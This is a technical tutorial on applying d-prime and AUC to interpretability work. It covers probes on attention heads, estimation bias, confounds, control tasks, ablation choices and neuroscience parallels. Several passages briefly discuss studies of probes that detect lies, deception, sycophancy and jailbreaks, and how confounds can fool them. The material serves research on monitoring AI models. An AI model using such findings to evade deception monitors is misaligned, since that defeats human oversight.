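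When sentences come in matched pairs, the relevant d-prime still uses the spread of scores within each class, because the model processes each sentence separately. Suppose each signal sentence has a twin that differs in one word, and the component scores about 1 higher on the signal sentence in every pair. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, d-prime is 1. If the differences between twins have a standard deviation of only 0.25, dividing by that instead would give 4.

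### D-prime for a list of numbers

There is also a d-prime for all 64 outputs at once. Write δ for the list of 64 differences between the class means, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each output within a class and how the outputs vary together. If both classes have the same covariance matrix, then

d-prime = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means. It equals the ordinary d-prime along the best possible direction, the one with weights Σ⁻¹δ.

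The direction that best separates two classes may differ from the difference of their means. Suppose two outputs each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and their correlation within each class is 0.8. The class means differ by 1 on the first output and are equal on the second. The difference of means therefore uses only the first output and gives a d-prime of 1. But because the outputs vary together within each class, subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cancels much of that variation. The means still differ by 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.6, and d-prime rises to about 1.67.

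The trouble is that δ and Σ have to be estimated. Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, worked out how much this inflates the result when the responses are normally distributed. Their formula is for Fisher information, which here is the squared d-prime divided by the squared difference between the two stimuli. With N outputs and T inputs per class, it implies that

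average measured d-prime² = (2T − 2)/(2T − N − 3) × (true d-prime² + 2N/T)

The 2N/T comes from noise in the estimated means. If an output has variance 1, its average over T inputs has variance 1/T, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2/T. Even if the true difference is zero, the squared measured difference therefore averages 2/T. Squares can't cancel, so over N outputs they add up to 2N/T on average.

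The fraction in front comes from inverting the covariance matrix. By chance, a finite sample shows too little spread in some directions and too much in others, and the inverse gives the most weight to the directions with too little.

For a head with 64 outputs and 100 inputs per class, 2N/T is 1.28 and the fraction is 198/133 = 1.49. Their product gives a squared d-prime of 1.91, so a head that carries no information about the class appears to have a d-prime of about 1.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.84.

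Computing d-prime on fresh inputs removes this inflation but makes the estimate too low, because weights fitted to a limited sample separate the classes less well than the best weights. The table shows approximate values for a head with 64 outputs. The last column uses a standard approximation for large numbers of outputs.

| Inputs per class | No class information, fitting inputs | True d-prime of 1, fitting inputs | True d-prime of 1, fresh inputs |
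|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With 100 inputs per class, the same head can come out at 1.8 or 0.55, depending on which inputs the researcher uses.

Kanitscheider and colleagues propose solving the formula for the true value. In their simulations with 50 model neurons and 250 trials per stimulus, this estimate was within 11% of the true information, while a decoder tested on fresh trials was within 24%. The decoder needed 1,000 trials to do as well. The correction requires more than (N + 2)/2 inputs per class, which is 33 for one head and 385 for the 768 outputs of a whole GPT-2 Small layer. For a head with no class information, the corrected square averages zero, so it is often negative and has no real square root. The correction also assumes independent inputs, and 100 sentences from five templates are not independent.

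*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) avoids the covariance matrix by dividing the distance between the class means by a single scale that pools the variance in all directions. The result is easy to compute, but it isn't a d-prime. If a head has 64 uncorrelated outputs, each with a variance of 1, and its class means are 2 apart, d-prime is 2. The total variance is 64, so dividing the distance by its square root, 8, gives 0.25.

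### Contrast sets that differ in more than one way

A component can separate two sets of sentences without responding to the difference the researcher had in mind. Suppose a head's score rises by 0.2 for every word in the sentence, and the "Anna" sentences are five words longer on average, so the class means are 1.0 apart. If sentence length has a standard deviation of two words within each class, it contributes a standard deviation of 0.4 to the scores. Unrelated variation contributes another 0.3, so the total standard deviation is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. D-prime is then 2.0, and it would drop to zero if the two classes had the same average length.

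A repeated word can do the same. In the sentence about Anna, Tom and the keys, the name "Tom" appears twice, and a head that only counts "Tom" would separate such sentences from those where Tom is the right answer. Repetition no longer signals that Tom is the wrong answer in "After Anna and Tom left Tom's office, Anna handed the keys to", where "Tom" appears twice and is the right answer.

If the two sets of prompts also differ in something like length, the obvious remedy is to match them on it. *Rift* (2026) measures how many directions a model's activity spreads over when it lies, and its lie prompts were longer than its honest ones. When it padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to match their length, the AUC stayed at 1.000 on 20 facts. But an AUC of 1 doesn't change until the classes begin to overlap, so it can miss a narrowing gap, and the ratio between the two classes fell from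 1.49 to 1.33. The padding also introduced a new difference, since only the honest prompts contained filler.

Another remedy is to subtract the part of the score that a suspected confound can predict. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does this for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. The AUC fell by at most 0.0038, so the probes were not detecting entropy. The paper still concludes that they appear to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers.

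A more general test is to train a classifier on the text alone, usually on word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that such a classifier detects sycophantic answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, and that probes on the model's activity add only 0.01 to 0.08. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reach 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). Wu and colleagues' detectors also look less impressive by this standard, since word counts reached 0.914 on their concepts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model's internals only to the extent that it beats the best baseline.

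A small margin means that the contrast set can't show whether the component tracks harmfulness or only words. If the harmful requests all contained the word "bomb", a head that really tracked harmfulness would score no better than word counts. In XSTest, alarming words occur in both classes, and Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters rather than whole words, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, which is better evidence than a higher AUC on an easier set. On OR-Bench the margin was 0.03 to 0.20.

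Testing on inputs with different surface cues also helps. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares correct contexts with copies that contain an error. Digits, units and length can still give the error away, so the paper trains without one type of error at a time and tests on that type. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on one source of malicious requests and tested it on another. In one case it flagged 7.5% of the new malicious requests and 9.4% of the new benign ones, a d-prime of −0.12. The probe no longer separated the two classes, so a badly placed criterion can't explain the result.

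### Control tasks

Even with a well-matched contrast set, a powerful probe might learn the classes by itself and rely little on the model's activity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used ELMo, an early language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained probes to predict the word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from those numbers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

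| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may exist only because words are easier to identify from it.

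Other researchers objected to how the control worked. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the best model for the control only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the method learned very little. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activity can't help predict random labels, since the activity identifies the word and the control requires nothing else. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the model's activity, which takes into account how difficult it is for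 the probe to predict them.

Recent papers often use a simpler control that shuffles the labels across inputs. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.33 with shuffled labels on a three-class task, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels across whole sequences and also finds control accuracy at baseline. These controls can expose a faulty test procedure that gives high scores even when the labels are unrelated to the inputs, but not a confound such as sentence length. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and length, so a probe that measured only length would still pass.

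*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with other checks, such as leaving whole types of scenario out of training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

A shuffle can also preserve a suspected confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves the control probe able to use only position. Subtracting the control probe's AUC from the real probe's AUC measures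 what the real probe detects beyond position. The average difference was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. For the head that tracks sentence length, shuffling labels only among sentences of the same length would give a difference of about zero.

All but the broadest of these checks require the researcher to think of the confound first. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests earlier lie-detection probes, most of which had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94, on a variant where the system prompt no longer reveals whether the answer is a lie. Many did much worse. On a Gemma 4 model, one probe was nearly perfect on all three of the paper's confound tests, but its AUC on this variant was 0.171, so it usually ranked the lie above the truth.

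## Measuring what an intervention on the component does to the separation

To find out whether the model's output depends on the head, a researcher has to change the head's output and check whether the model still separates "Anna" sentences from "Tom" sentences. A high activation separation alone doesn't show this dependence.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

To test how a head's score affects the model's predictions, a researcher can force the score to a chosen value on every sentence and let the later layers run as usual. Just selecting sentences where the score happened to be high is not enough, because those sentences may differ from the others in many ways, any of which could explain the predictions. Statisticians write the intervention as do(score = v). Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* describes it as replacing the equation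 that normally determines the head's activity with a constant, which cuts the head off from its inputs. By this standard, probes show only association, while ablation and activation patching are interventions.

D-prime becomes a causal measure when the researcher computes it on the model's output with and without an intervention. The decision variable is the logit difference, the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom", and the result is the separation loss:

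separation loss = output d-prime of the intact model − output d-prime with the head ablated

A positive loss means the model separates the classes less well without the head. The loss can also be negative, for instance if the head only added noise.

The same subtraction works with AUCs, but it understates losses on tasks the model does well, because the AUC changes little near the top of its range.

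With 100 sentences per class and a d-prime of 2, the standard error of d-prime is about 0.17. The standard error of the loss in d-prime is often smaller, because d-prime before and after the intervention is computed from the same sentences, and an unusual sentence tends to affect both values. To estimate this error, the researcher can repeatedly draw sentences at random with replacement, compute both d-primes on each draw, and measure how much their difference varies across draws.

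### What accuracy and the average logit difference miss

Accuracy is the obvious alternative to d-prime here. Suppose the intact model's logit difference averages +1 on "Anna" sentences and −1 on "Tom" sentences, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. D-prime is then 2. The model's answer is whichever name has the higher logit, so its criterion is at 0 and its accuracy is 84%.

Now an ablation lowers both means by 1.5, to −0.5 and −2.5. The means are still 2 apart and the spread is still 1, so d-prime is still 2. The head was pushing the model towards "Anna" by the same amount on every sentence. Without that push, the model gets only 31% of the "Anna" sentences right but 99% of the "Tom" sentences, which averages 65%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the head helped the model tell the sentences apart.

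Interpretability researchers more often report the average logit difference in favour of the right name. This measure has a different weakness. The table shows what four possible ablations would do to the same model.

| Effect of the ablation | Accuracy | Average lead of the right name | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 84% | 1.0 | 2 |
| Lowers both means by 1.5 | 65% | 1.0 | 2 |
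| Halves every logit difference | 84% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Doubles the spread | 69% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Halves the distance between the means | 69% | 0.5 | 1 |

With equal numbers of each class, the average lead is half the distance between the class means. Like d-prime, it is therefore unaffected by a constant push, but it also doesn't depend on the spread. An ablation that halves every logit difference halves the average lead without changing any of the model's choices between the two names. An ablation that doubles the spread raises the error rate from 16% to 31% but doesn't change the average lead.

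D-prime also misses some effects of an ablation. An ablation can make the model answer "Tom" to 69% of the "Anna" sentences, a clear change in behaviour, while the separation loss is zero. The researcher should therefore report the shift in the model's criterion alongside the loss. In this case the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the class means, has moved from 0 to 1.5, a strong bias towards "Tom". *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, a plan for reanalysing earlier studies, makes the same distinction for interventions on people. It uses signal detection theory to measure an intervention's effect on how well people tell true news from false, separately from its other effects on their judgments.

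### The Mechanistic Validity framework

A formula close to separation loss appears on the website of Mechanistic Validity. Its framework covers claims that a particular component performs a particular computation, and it sorts the evidence into five kinds of validity. For example, construct validity concerns whether the claim is coherent and testable, and internal validity whether the component does the computation or merely takes part in it. The framework introduces no measurement methods of its own, and its main principle is that one high score can't validate a claim about a circuit.

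The project's overview has no named author, and its formal definitions are dated 16 May 2026. Its authority therefore depends on its arguments and the papers it cites.

Mechanistic Validity's overview, *Instruments*, counts 58 tests, 13 of them causal. It names nine of the causal tests, and other pages name three more. None of these twelve is based on signal detection theory, and the overview doesn't name the thirteenth, A12. The project uses the theory mostly to judge measuring instruments, such as methods that search for circuit members. Its table matching criteria to tests, *D — How to Choose an Instrument*, mentions the area under the ROC curve only for that purpose.

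The closest formula is for necessity, in Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity*:

necessity = (f intact − f with the component ablated) / f intact

where f is some measure of the behaviour. When f is the average lead of the right name, necessity is the proportion by which the class means move closer together. An ablation that halves every logit difference then has a necessity of 0.5, although the model discriminates as well as before, and one that doubles the spread has a necessity of 0. Using output d-prime as f gives 0 and 0.5 instead. The page also asks for a comparison with randomly chosen components of the same number, which is sensible for separation loss as well, since removing almost anything from a network may do some damage.

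### Keeping only the component

Separation loss shows what the model loses without a component. The reverse test ablates everything else and computes output d-prime on what is left. This test is usually uninformative for a single head and suits whole circuits better. A name-mover head, for example, relies on earlier heads to determine which name to copy, so it may separate nothing by itself even if the model depends on it.

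Mechanistic Validity's version divides the circuit's performance by the full model's. With d-prime, this ratio can exceed 100%, and it depends on the type of ablation. Suppose the circuit contributes the whole distance of 2 between the class means and a variance of 0.25, and the rest of the model contributes only noise, with a variance of 0.75. The full model then has a variance of 1 and a d-prime of 2. Replacing the rest with its average output removes its noise, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.5, a d-prime of 4 and a ratio of 200%. If the researcher instead replaces the rest with its output on random other sentences, the noise stays, so d-prime is 2 and the ratio is 100%.

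A gentler test starts from a run in which the model gives the wrong answer and restores only the component. Researchers usually score this form of activation patching as

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is an average logit difference. "Clean" is the run on the original sentences, "corrupted" is the run on the altered ones, and "patched" is the altered run with the component's clean output pasted in. Restoring one component usually gives a better result than isolating it, because the rest of the model still works.

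### Comparing the effects on individual sentences

A researcher can also ask whether the head affects the two classes differently. For each sentence, they calculate the head's effect by subtracting the logit difference after ablation from the logit difference before it. The AUC of these effects is the chance that the effect is larger for a random "Anna" sentence than for a random "Tom" sentence.

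Mechanistic Validity's *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE* describes a related calculation that averages the ablation effects separately for each group of inputs, because an overall average can hide when a component matters. Unlike two averages, the AUC shows how much the groups overlap.

If the head pushes every sentence towards "Anna" by 1.5, all the effects are equal and the AUC is 0.5. If it pushes "Anna" sentences towards "Anna" and "Tom" sentences towards "Tom", the AUC is above 0.5. But a high AUC doesn't mean that the head contributes much to the separation. A head that adds 0.01 to every "Anna" sentence and subtracts 0.01 from every "Tom" sentence has an AUC of 1, yet removing it lowers output d-prime only from 2.00 to 1.98.

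The index may also add little to what observation already showed. If the head acts directly on the output and nothing later responds to it, replacing it with its average changes each logit difference by exactly the head's contribution minus a constant. The AUC of the effects then equals the AUC of that contribution, which a researcher could have computed without ablation.

### A head that only cancels noise

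A component can have high activation separation but low separation loss, or the reverse. Researchers have looked for such mismatches in both brains and artificial networks. Two simple constructions show how they arise.

In the first, keys in the sentence pull the model's choice towards "Tom" and a necklace pulls it towards "Anna", whichever name is right. This pull is noise that averages zero across sentences in both classes and has a variance of 4. One head responds to the object and cancels half of the pull, which halves the noise's standard deviation and reduces its variance to 1. Other heads supply the signal, which separates the class means by 2.

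The head's output depends only on the object and has the same distribution in both classes, so its activation separation is 0 and its AUC is 0.5. With the head in place, the model's output d-prime is 2/√1 = 2. Ablating the head restores the full noise, and the model's output d-prime falls to 2/√4 = 1. A researcher who kept only heads with a high activation separation would discard a head that accounts for half of the model's d-prime.

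The head's output is useful only in combination with the rest, like the second of the two correlated outputs in the earlier example. A probe on this head alone will miss this contribution. The AUC of the individual effects will also miss it, because the head moves both classes by the same range of amounts.

Activation patching can also miss this head's effect. It usually pairs the original sentence with one that differs only in who hands over the object. Both sentences mention the keys, so the head's output is the same in both, and copying it from one run into the other changes nothing. The share restored is therefore zero, even though removing the head nearly doubles the model's errors.

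### A signal that nothing reads

The second construction reverses the pattern, so the activation separation is high and the separation loss is zero. The running sum of component outputs in GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers at each word, and later components read from it by multiplying it by their own weights. A head may write the class into a combination of these numbers that none of the later weights respond to. Its activity could then separate the classes perfectly, but ablating it would not change the output.

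In a trained network, the loss would more likely be small than exactly zero. The model rescales the whole sum before each later component reads it, so even a pattern that no later component reads slightly affects the size of everything else.

Mechanistic Validity's *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* gives a formula for whether a later head B is wired to read what an earlier head A writes:

connection = ‖W_O × W_Q‖ / (‖W_O‖ × ‖W_Q‖)

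Here W_O holds the weights with which A writes its output, W_Q holds the weights with which B computes its queries, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A connection of 0.1 can be strong. In GPT-2 Small, where each head maps 64 numbers into the 768-dimensional residual stream, two random sets of weights have a connection of about 1/√768 = 0.036. If both heads use the same 64 directions equally, the connection is 0.125. It reaches 1 only if each head uses a single direction and that direction is the same for both.

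This check can suggest why a separation loss is zero, but it can't replace the ablation. The formula covers only one of several routes, since B also reads the sum when it decides what to copy, and A's output can reach the logits without passing through any other head. It also compares the two heads' weights as a whole, although the class may occupy only one direction. A connection between the heads may also go unused on these sentences, as Mechanistic Validity points out.

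### What to put in the head's place

Zero, mean and resample ablation replace a head's output in different ways, so they can reduce the separation by different amounts. For example, a head might contribute +0.5 on every "Anna" sentence and −0.5 on every "Tom" sentence, which is half of the distance between the class means. The rest of the model contributes the other half and all of the noise, which has a variance of 1.

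| Replacement for the head's output | Distance between means | Standard deviation | Output d-prime | Separation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Its output on another sentence of the same class | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero, or its average over both classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its output on a random sentence of either class | 1 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Its output on a sentence of the other class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

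Resample ablation reduces the separation slightly more than mean ablation because it adds noise. The replacement is randomly +0.5 or −0.5, which raises the variance from 1 to 1.25. Taking the replacement from the other class, a form of activation patching, reduces the separation twice as much as mean ablation because the head's output then favors the wrong class. All these values are correct, but each compares the head with a different substitute, so a reported loss has to include the type of ablation.

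Same-class replacement leaves the class signal in place and scrambles everything else, so applying it to this head doesn't lower output d-prime. If it were applied to the noise-cancelling head, the head's output would cancel the pull of the wrong object, raising the noise variance from 1 to 5 and lowering output d-prime from 2 to 0.89. Comparing the two kinds of resampling can therefore show whether a head matters because it carries the class or because it corrects for something else.

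Zero and mean ablation give the same d-prime when the head's contribution is added directly to the output, because the resulting outputs differ only by a constant. They can still give different accuracies. If a head contributes an average of +1.5 in both classes, zero ablation produces the fall in accuracy from 84% to 65%, while mean ablation leaves it at 84%.

The choice between zeroing, averaging and resampling also affects d-prime, because real networks do more than add their components' outputs. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism* judges the three methods by the philosopher James Woodward's account of a good intervention. The intervention should affect the outcome only through the component, and the relationship between the two should hold over a range of values. Setting a head to exactly zero may push later layers into unusual behaviour, so part of the measured effect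 may be unrelated to the information the head carried. According to the page, the average is more natural but still a single point, and resampling is preferable because it tries many values that really occur.

The average can be unnatural too, which is why the project's page on internal validity lists it with zero. A head that always outputs +0.5 or −0.5 has an average of 0, a value it never takes. Resampled values are all real, but they may not fit the sentence, so later layers can receive a combination that never occurs in normal use.

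How much the choice of ablation method matters depends partly on the circuit. Mechanistic Validity reports that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that one circuit reproduced 87% of the model's behaviour under mean ablation and less than 50% under other methods. It recommends comparing at least two methods.

The project's page on Woodward also proposes adding noise to the component instead of replacing its output. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times that of the component's activity, and the researcher checks whether the output gets steadily worse. The page scores the result by the fall in the logit difference. But if the component's output is added to the logits, noise with a mean of zero leaves the average logit difference unchanged, however strong it is, though it would lower d-prime. For a head whose activity has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the output,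 the four levels would lower d-prime from 2 to 1.94, 1.79, 1.41 and 0.89.

Even a smooth decline of this kind doesn't show that the head carries information about the class. Injecting the same noise into any head with a route to the output would produce such a decline, even if the head normally outputs a constant. The curve measures how sensitive the output is to noise at that point in the network.

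### When other components compensate

Ablating a head can also change what the other heads do. Suppose a name-mover head contributes half of the distance of 2 between the class means, and some backup heads are inactive while it works. Ablating the name-mover activates the backups, which supply 0.8 of the missing 1.0. Output d-prime therefore falls only from 2 to 1.8, a separation loss of 0.2. The loss is zero if only the backups are ablated and 1.0 if they are ablated together with the name-mover.

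To measure what the head normally contributes, the researcher can ablate it while holding the later heads at their values from the intact run. The backups then cannot compensate, and the loss is 1.0, which is how much of the separation came through the head in normal operation. The 0.2 predicts what the model would lose if someone deleted the head.

Rescaling also compensates for an ablation. Removing a head with a large output shrinks the running sum, so the model multiplies what remains by a larger factor. If everything that remains grows by 25% on every sentence, the average lead of the right name is also 25% larger than it would be without the rescaling, but d-prime stays the same because the spread grows by the same factor. If the factor varies between sentences, d-prime may change too, and Mechanistic Validity suggests repeating the ablation with the rescaling frozen.

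Removing several heads together can reduce d-prime by more than the sum of their separate losses, even when no head compensates for another. Suppose four independent heads each contribute a class difference of 1 and a noise variance of 1, and nothing else affects the output. Together they have a class difference of 4 and a standard deviation of √4 = 2, so d-prime is 2. Removing one head leaves 3/√3 = 1.73, a loss of 0.27. Removing three leaves 1, a loss of 1.00, which is more than three times the loss from removing one. Squared d-prime, however, falls from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, so removing each head reduces it by the same amount. The researcher can therefore check squared values before concluding that the heads back each other up, although losses in squared d-prime add up exactly only if the heads are independent and the model weights them well.

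Neuroscientists have long distinguished destroying tissue, which tests whether a region is necessary, from stimulating it, which tests whether it is sufficient. Mechanistic Validity likens ablation to destroying tissue and patching to stimulating it, and notes that a component with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary. A near-zero loss of separation after ablation is also ambiguous because the component may do nothing for the task or the ablation may have been poor. Mechanistic Validity's *philosophy of science* treats this as an instance of the old problem that a failed test can always mean one of the background assumptions was wrong.

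### Computing a distinction or passing it on

Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* points out that a component can be necessary for the separation without computing it. If one head determines which name is correct and a second head only relays the answer, ablating either removes the signal, and the separation losses can be equal. Early components are especially likely to look important because all later components depend on their output.

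In one sense, no component creates class information. A component's output is a fixed function of its inputs, so a classifier given all the inputs could compute the output and then apply any rule that sorts sentences by that output. The best possible classifier can therefore do no better on the output than on all the component's inputs.

A component can still make the information easier to use. For example, a sentence might begin with either "Anna and Tom" or "Tom and Anna", and either person might hand over the keys. The signal class is sentences where the person named first is the giver. Let u be +1 if the first name is "Anna" and −1 if it is "Tom", and let v be +1 if the giver is Anna and −1 if it is Tom. The four combinations of u and v are equally common.

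| First name (u) | Giver (v) | Class | u × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (+1) | Anna (+1) | Signal | +1 |
| Tom (−1) | Tom (−1) | Signal | +1 |
| Anna (+1) | Tom (−1) | Noise | −1 |
| Tom (−1) | Anna (+1) | Noise | −1 |

Together, u and v determine the class. But both have a mean of 0 in each class, so every weighted sum of them has a d-prime of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. A component that multiplies them outputs +1 for every signal sentence and −1 for every noise sentence. This raises the highest AUC a linear probe can reach from 0.5 to 1 without adding any information.

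A researcher can test whether the component contributes to the separation by training the same kind of linear probe on its inputs and on its output, then comparing the two probes on sentences they weren't trained on. If the probe already separates the classes on the inputs, the component may only be passing the distinction on. If the probe works only on the output, the component contributes to the separation.

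A comparison of how well the classes separate before and after a component has to include everything the component receives. An attention head takes information from earlier words, so a probe on the last word alone might show no separation before the head and a large separation after it, even if the head only copied a result from elsewhere in the sentence. The inputs also contain many more numbers than the output, so a probe trained on too few sentences will underestimate how well the inputs separate the classes.

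If many different computations pass through a component, ablating it will cause a large separation loss on most of them. Mechanistic Validity therefore recommends repeating the ablation on a related task and comparing the damage. For the names task, it suggests subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between forms like "is" and "are". Arithmetic would be too different to be informative. The best evidence is a pair of circuits where ablating one damages only the first task and ablating the other damages only the second. This shows that each circuit is specific to its task, though a circuit that only carries information for one task would give the same result.

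### What a causal reading takes for granted

A researcher needs identification assumptions to interpret a drop in separation as a head's contribution to a task. These are the conditions under which a measured number equals the causal quantity of interest. Lin and Liu audited 10 interpretability papers from four lines of research and found that none had a section on these assumptions. The papers tended to present scores such as ablation effects as causal support without stating the assumptions this required.

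Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with and without the head and record both outcomes, so they don't need to assume that two groups are alike. In a drug trial, by contrast, nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the drug, so researchers compare different patients and rely on random assignment to make the groups similar.

The other assumptions depend on the researcher's choices. If the aim is to remove the class signal, the replacement must not carry information about the class, so it can't be resampled from the same class. Later layers have to respond to the replacement roughly as they would to a normal value. The researcher must also decide whether compensation by other heads counts as part of the effect.

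Even when all of these hold, a large loss doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that could explain the behaviour. *Mechanistic Validity* cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour equally well. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a stricter procedure, in which researchers register a prediction, test it on models they hadn't yet examined, intervene with controls and at several strengths, and then check whether the claim holds on inputs unlike the original ones.

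The measurement also requires an assumption about the contrast set, because the intervention changes the head and not the class of the sentence. In the earlier example, the head that tracks sentence length can also have a large separation loss if later layers use length to choose a name. That loss is a causal effect, but it comes from length. A contrast set matched for length would reveal this, but ablating the head with a different method won't.

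## What brain research found with the same indices

Neuroscientists compared the separation in single cells with the behaviour of the whole animal decades before anyone ablated an attention head. Much of this work centres on two brain areas in macaque monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion, each most strongly to one direction. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) change their firing gradually as evidence builds up for or against an eye movement to a particular place. LIP activity predicts the monkey's choices much better than MT activity does. Yet silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgments, while silencing LIP barely affected them. Later experiments have complicated the result for LIP.

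### The neurometric function

Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, recorded from 216 MT neurons in three monkeys. On each trial, the monkey watched the dots for two seconds. A fraction of the dots, called the coherence, moved together in one direction, while the rest jumped about at random. The monkey then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. For each neuron, the researchers put the dots in the part of the visual field where it responded, moved them at its preferred speed, and used either its preferred direction or the opposite one.

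The signal class is the trials with motion in the preferred direction, the noise class is the trials with the opposite motion, and the decision variable is the number of impulses the neuron fired. The researchers computed an AUC at each coherence. For one neuron it was 0.51 at a coherence of 0.8% and 0.99 at 12.8%. Plotting the AUC against coherence gives the neurometric function. Its counterpart for the animal, the psychometric function, plots the share of correct choices. Both curves rise from 0.5 to 1, and the researchers fitted them with the same formula:

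share correct = 1 − 0.5 × exp(−(coherence / α)^β)

Here β sets the steepness and α is the threshold, the coherence that gives 82% correct. The example neuron had a threshold of 4.4%, and the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1%.

Such close agreement was typical. The neuron's threshold averaged 1.19 times the monkey's, and for 109 of the 216 neurons, the neuron's and the monkey's curves did not differ significantly.

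However, the comparison favors the neuron. An AUC measures accuracy on pairs of cases, but the monkey saw only one display per trial. The researchers therefore had to imagine an "antineuron" that prefers the opposite direction, and an observer who picks the preferred direction of whichever neuron fires more. If the neuron's responses to both directions are normally distributed with equal spread, a neuron with an AUC of 0.82 would be right on only 74% of trials without its antineuron.

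The agreement also depends on the task. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* used displays tailored to each neuron. With moving plaid patterns, *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* found that MT neurons had thresholds averaging 12 times the animal's in one monkey and 16 times in another. (Some researchers plot d-prime instead of the AUC, as *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* does for 165 MT neurons.)

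A good neurometric function does not by itself show that the monkey used the neuron. Across the 216 experiments, the correlation between the neuron's threshold and the monkey's was only 0.29, and most of that came from differences between the three animals. In one case the neuron's threshold was 4.7% and the monkey's was 13.0%, so the monkey would have done far better if it had relied on that neuron and its partner.

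It may seem odd that a monkey with so many MT neurons does no better than one of them. Shared noise could explain it. Averaging N equally good neurons whose noise has a correlation of r multiplies d-prime by

√(N / (1 + (N − 1) × r))

If r is 0.2, this factor never exceeds 2.24, so even an unlimited number of such neurons would separate the directions no better than five independent ones. Britten and colleagues therefore left open whether the pool was a few independent neurons or a much larger number with correlated noise.

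### Choice probability

A second index is closer to behaviour because it sorts trials by the animal's choice. When the motion is weak, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus on different trials. In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) held the stimulus fixed and compared a neuron's firing when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction with its firing when the monkey chose the opposite direction. They named the AUC between these two sets of trials choice probability.

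The index averaged about 0.55 across 299 neurons in four monkeys. On average, the neurons fired about 7% more on trials where the monkey chose their preferred direction. The effect was small, and the estimate for a neuron became reliable only with about 100 trials for each choice. To get enough trials, the researchers pooled different coherences after rescaling the firing rates at each to the same mean and standard deviation. Without rescaling, strong motion would have raised both the firing and the number of preferred choices, and the index would have measured the stimulus again. Even with pooling, only about a quarter of the neurons had an index significantly different from 0.5 when tested individually.

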